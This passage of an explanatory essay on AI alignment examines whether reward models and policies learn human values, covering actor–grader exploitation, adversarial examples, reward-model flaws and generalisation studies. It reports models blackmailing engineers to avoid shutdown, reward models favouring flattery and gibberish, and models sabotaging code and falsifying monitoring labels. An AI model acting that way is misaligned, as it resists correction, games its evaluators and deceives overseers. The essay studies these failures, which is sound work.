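Carlsmith mainly worries that the argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with experience machines, or with endless repetition of the best experience. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future if they had complete control of it. Classical and negative utilitarians often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but very different ideals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, so their ideal is a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so theirs is an empty one.

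Yudkowsky expects values to go wrong more easily than beliefs because someone with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can learn from them, but nothing similar corrects a value that fits every case seen so far and fails elsewhere. Carlsmith replies that this is just as true of humans, and that nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that people would all reach similar values if they reflected for long enough.

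Still, Carlsmith expects that very many people would do far better with such power than a machine that cared only about paperclips. If that's right, some differences in values aren't disastrous even under extreme optimisation, and the general argument is too strong. This doesn't settle whether the differences between people and AI systems would be disastrous.

### Agents that optimise against an evaluator

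Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, agree with Soares that an unlimited search will find errors in any evaluator, and they blame the search. The design they criticise has two parts: an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The actor's only aim is a high grade, so it looks for plans that the grader overrates. Turner and Baker think better graders don't solve this, because the actor will keep looking for whatever errors remain.

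They illustrate the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, while in the other he cares only about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard work. At first both boys study. As the second boy learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. Much later, he works out that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head to the left at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

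The mother would rate the scribbles highest whichever son she has. The son who cares about work has no reason to look for them, because they wouldn't help him get work done.

In a follow-up essay, Turner applies the same reasoning to a value that someone really holds, a liking for candy. On this account, the liking is a large collection of learned responses, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning to get some when hungry. If a scientist searched for whatever activated the underlying brain cells most strongly, the result would probably be a strange input that has little to do with candy. Nobody would conclude from this that the person didn't like candy. A person who lost a few of these responses would also still like candy, so the value doesn't have to be exact.

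If this account of human motivation is right, a model can have the right value even if its highest-rated example is strange. The account is speculative, but its conclusion fits the findings on peak shift, where an animal responds most strongly to something other than what it learned to seek.

Turner and Baker also disagree with Yudkowsky about what makes the problem hard. They argue that a sufficiently powerful actor would exploit a grader even for a simple task, such as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. So the complexity of human values can't be the whole explanation, and a perfect list of everything people care about wouldn't solve the problem.

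Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide the search instead of serving as its target. In a rough sketch, an agent that values diamonds starts with an empty plan, thinks of five possible changes, adopts the first that it expects to lead to more diamonds, and repeats the process. It could consider searching for plans that fool its own judgement, but it wouldn't run that search because it would predict that doing so leads to fewer diamonds. This depends on the agent recognising which lines of thought are likely to fool it.

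The proposal drew several objections:

- **It may only move the problem.** An agent that acts on its own values can't be accused of fooling an outside grader, but training may have given it the wrong values. To prefer this design, one has to show that wrong values are less likely or less harmful than a fooled grader, and one critic complained that the argument leaves out this comparison.
- **Competitors may search harder.** If a more thorough search usually finds better plans, agents that hold back will lose to agents that don't. Turner replies that a maximal search wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its evaluator against bad plans that it generates itself. That is a good argument against unlimited search. It is weaker against searching somewhat harder than a rival.
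- **Planning is too useful to give up.** A critic in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that if planning is dangerous, developers will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. The reply was that planning is fine, provided that the agent plans for diamonds and not for a high rating from something that evaluates diamond plans.

Even if no agent searches for an evaluator's weak points, rare mistakes can still matter. If each decision has a chance ε of a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

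1 − (1 − ε)^n

If the error rate per decision, ε, is one in a million, the chance of at least one error is 1% after 10,000 decisions and 63% after a million. A face generator with this error rate would be excellent, since a deformed face does no harm and the developer can use it to improve the next version. The same rate might be unacceptable for a system whose mistakes could be irreversible. People can also check a face at a glance, but they can't always tell whether a complicated plan will turn out well.

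This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require withstanding every possible attack. A bridge has to survive rare storms, but not sabotage by an engineer with unlimited time to look for its weakest bolt. One of Grace's defenders similarly doubted that success requires a scorer that can resist an arbitrarily capable adversary.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The argument continued in 2025, when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu) criticized a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares as unfalsifiable. A strange maximal example can be evidence about values only if rival explanations of it predict different observations. There are at least three such explanations.

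One possibility is a *brittle scorer*, a model that has learned the concept but gives arbitrary scores to inputs far from its training data. The straight line fitted to answers with little detail is an example, since it was accurate over the range of data it was fitted to.

Another possibility is *missing content*, where the model's concept leaves out something people care about, perhaps because the training data didn't require it. For example, a reward model might have learned to reward confidence and detail without learning to reward accuracy as much.

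The third is *unseen patterns*, which comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for some other class, and relabelled it with that wrong class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these altered pictures. Although nearly every label looked wrong to a person, the new classifier was right 63% of the time on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing.

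The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that are also associated with the correct class in ordinary photographs. A network that uses them is responding to something real that people don't notice. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran made altered images that fooled one classifier but not others and were no use for training a new one. Image classifiers can therefore have both kinds of fault, and a given example could show either.

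The three explanations make roughly the following predictions about a fault that a search has found.

| Explanation | Do other models share it? | Does it affect ordinary use? | What does adversarial training do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle scorer | Seldom, unless they had very similar training | Hardly at all | Removes it at no cost to ordinary accuracy |
| Missing content | Yes, if their data lacks the same thing | Yes, in a milder form | Removes some symptoms, but not the cause unless the new data supplies what was missing |
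| Unseen patterns | Yes, widely | Yes, by improving accuracy in a way people can't explain | Removes it but lowers ordinary accuracy |

Evidence on transfer suggests that the most extreme examples result from brittle scorers. Euphoric images had little or no effect on models other than their target, and Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of the three leading reward models they attacked. Zhang and colleagues attacked the two Skywork models separately, so their results don't show whether the same string of gibberish would score highly on both.

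Models share milder faults much more widely. Every model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded the same habits, such as writing lists. In the one-word tests, ten reward models agreed with each other considerably more than they agreed with people. We would expect this if the models were missing content, but models with a common base model or similar training data could also share a brittle spot.

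Duan and colleagues showed with scrambled passages that text also has patterns that models can use and people can't. If the Skywork gibberish scored high because of such patterns, reward models from other developers should also give it a high score.

The evidence from ordinary use divides the same way. Chatbots don't answer requests with strings of code fragments, and the Skywork model chooses well between normal answers despite its scores for such strings. But reward models do overrate excessive length, flattery and overconfidence in ordinary comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that flattery can reach users.

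The preference model that penalised web addresses was responding to a real regularity in its training data. This resembles the case of patterns that people don't see, but imperfectly, because a person can easily see a web address. People just wouldn't treat one as a reason to reject an answer they had asked for.

Adversarial training had opposite effects on accuracy for images and text. Santurkar and colleagues' robust ImageNet classifier had recognisable maximal examples but was much less accurate than an ordinary one. Ilyas and colleagues would expect this, because robust training prevents a classifier from using patterns that are helpful but easy to disturb. The reward model that Bukharin and colleagues repaired became slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so whatever the repair removed had not been helping. This suggests the reward model was brittle, though the researchers only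 showed that their own attack no longer worked. Even after robust training, one of Santurkar and colleagues' classifiers associated horses with blue sky, which is a mistake about what horses are.

Scale doesn't separate the three explanations very well. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before answers got worse, which is consistent with all three. The Skywork model still gave its highest known scores to gibberish, even after training on 26 million comparisons. More comparisons between ordinary answers probably would not help if the scorer is brittle on other kinds of answers, or if the comparisons all lack the same thing.

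The most shocking top-rated examples therefore probably tell us the least about a model's values. A string of code fragments seems to show little more than that nobody trained the scorer on such strings. An answer that is slightly too long or too agreeable is better evidence that the concept is missing something, because the scorer had plenty of data on answers like that.

### A scorer's values and a policy's values

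So far the question has been what a scorer has learned. But the policy trained on a reward model can favour different things from the reward model itself. The policy is the model that acts, and developers usually don't release the reward model to the public as a chatbot.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using only answers the policy has written, so an answer it never writes has no effect, whatever its score. Suppose the policy would write some high-scoring gibberish once in a trillion answers. A training run with 100 million answers would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. If two reward models gave the same scores to every answer written during training but completely different scores to gibberish, they would produce the same policy, given the same random draws. A reward model's highest-rated example is therefore no evidence about the policy's values unless the policy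 writes similar answers during training.

This changes if the developer keeps using the reward model after training. Best-of-N sampling, for example, is a small version of the actor and grader that Turner and Baker describe, since it selects the answer the grader rates highest. Their criticism applies to systems that choose actions this way, but not to the mere use of a grader during training, because a policy trained with a grader may or may not end up seeking high grades.

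A flawless reward model wouldn't guarantee a good policy either, because it can only score what the policy does in training, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour there. The two boys in the story would get equally good reports in their first year. In a trivial but real example, OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality, so training changed behaviour outside the setting where the reward applied.

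Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. Several participants in the 2022 discussion said they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, but doubted that it would care about them. Others answered that when Yudkowsky first wrote about fragile values, it was far from obvious that a machine could learn such a complicated concept before it became dangerous. If Grace is right about faces, machines can learn the concept, which removes one obstacle but doesn't show that training will make a policy act on it.

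A language model's ratings can differ from its behaviour. For example, it may correctly rate a blunt answer as more useful than a flattering one and still write the flattering one, because its training rewarded flattery. Anyone who examined only its ratings would conclude that it had learned the right values.

### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

For a policy, the practical counterpart of a maximal example is a situation unlike those it was trained on. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several developers, including Anthropic's own Claude models, in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such behaviour without simply teaching a model to pass the test.

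In experiments on older Claude models, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma worked better. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, describes these dilemmas as ambiguous situations in which the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this training cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

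The model's improvement after practice at advising people suggests that it learned a broader lesson, which applied both to a user's temptations and to its own. The practice would not have helped if the model had only learned to spot the blackmail test. This is encouraging for Grace's side of the argument, because the values extended beyond the examples used to teach them. However, the fictional dilemmas are only one kind of unfamiliar situation.

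Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, never resorting to blackmail, whereas the earlier Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Once developers choose training methods partly by their models' test results, the test becomes a scorer that they are optimising against, and a model can get the maximum score without having the quality the test was meant to measure. The direct training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments partly showed this effect, since it raised the test score but left the audit results unchanged.

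Audits have the same limitation. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. The paper cautions that automated audits such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Heavy training on mathematics and code, for example, usually doesn't reward the behaviour the earlier training was meant to instil, so nothing in it would directly preserve that behaviour.

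Models have continued to fail in new ways in new situations. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. Such case studies can't establish how common these failures are, but they show that eliminating blackmail in one set of dilemmas isn't enough to predict how models will behave in others.

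Good behaviour can fail to carry over to new contexts even when nobody is optimising for a high score. If a policy behaves well only in familiar contexts, an ordinary user with an unusual problem can take it outside them.
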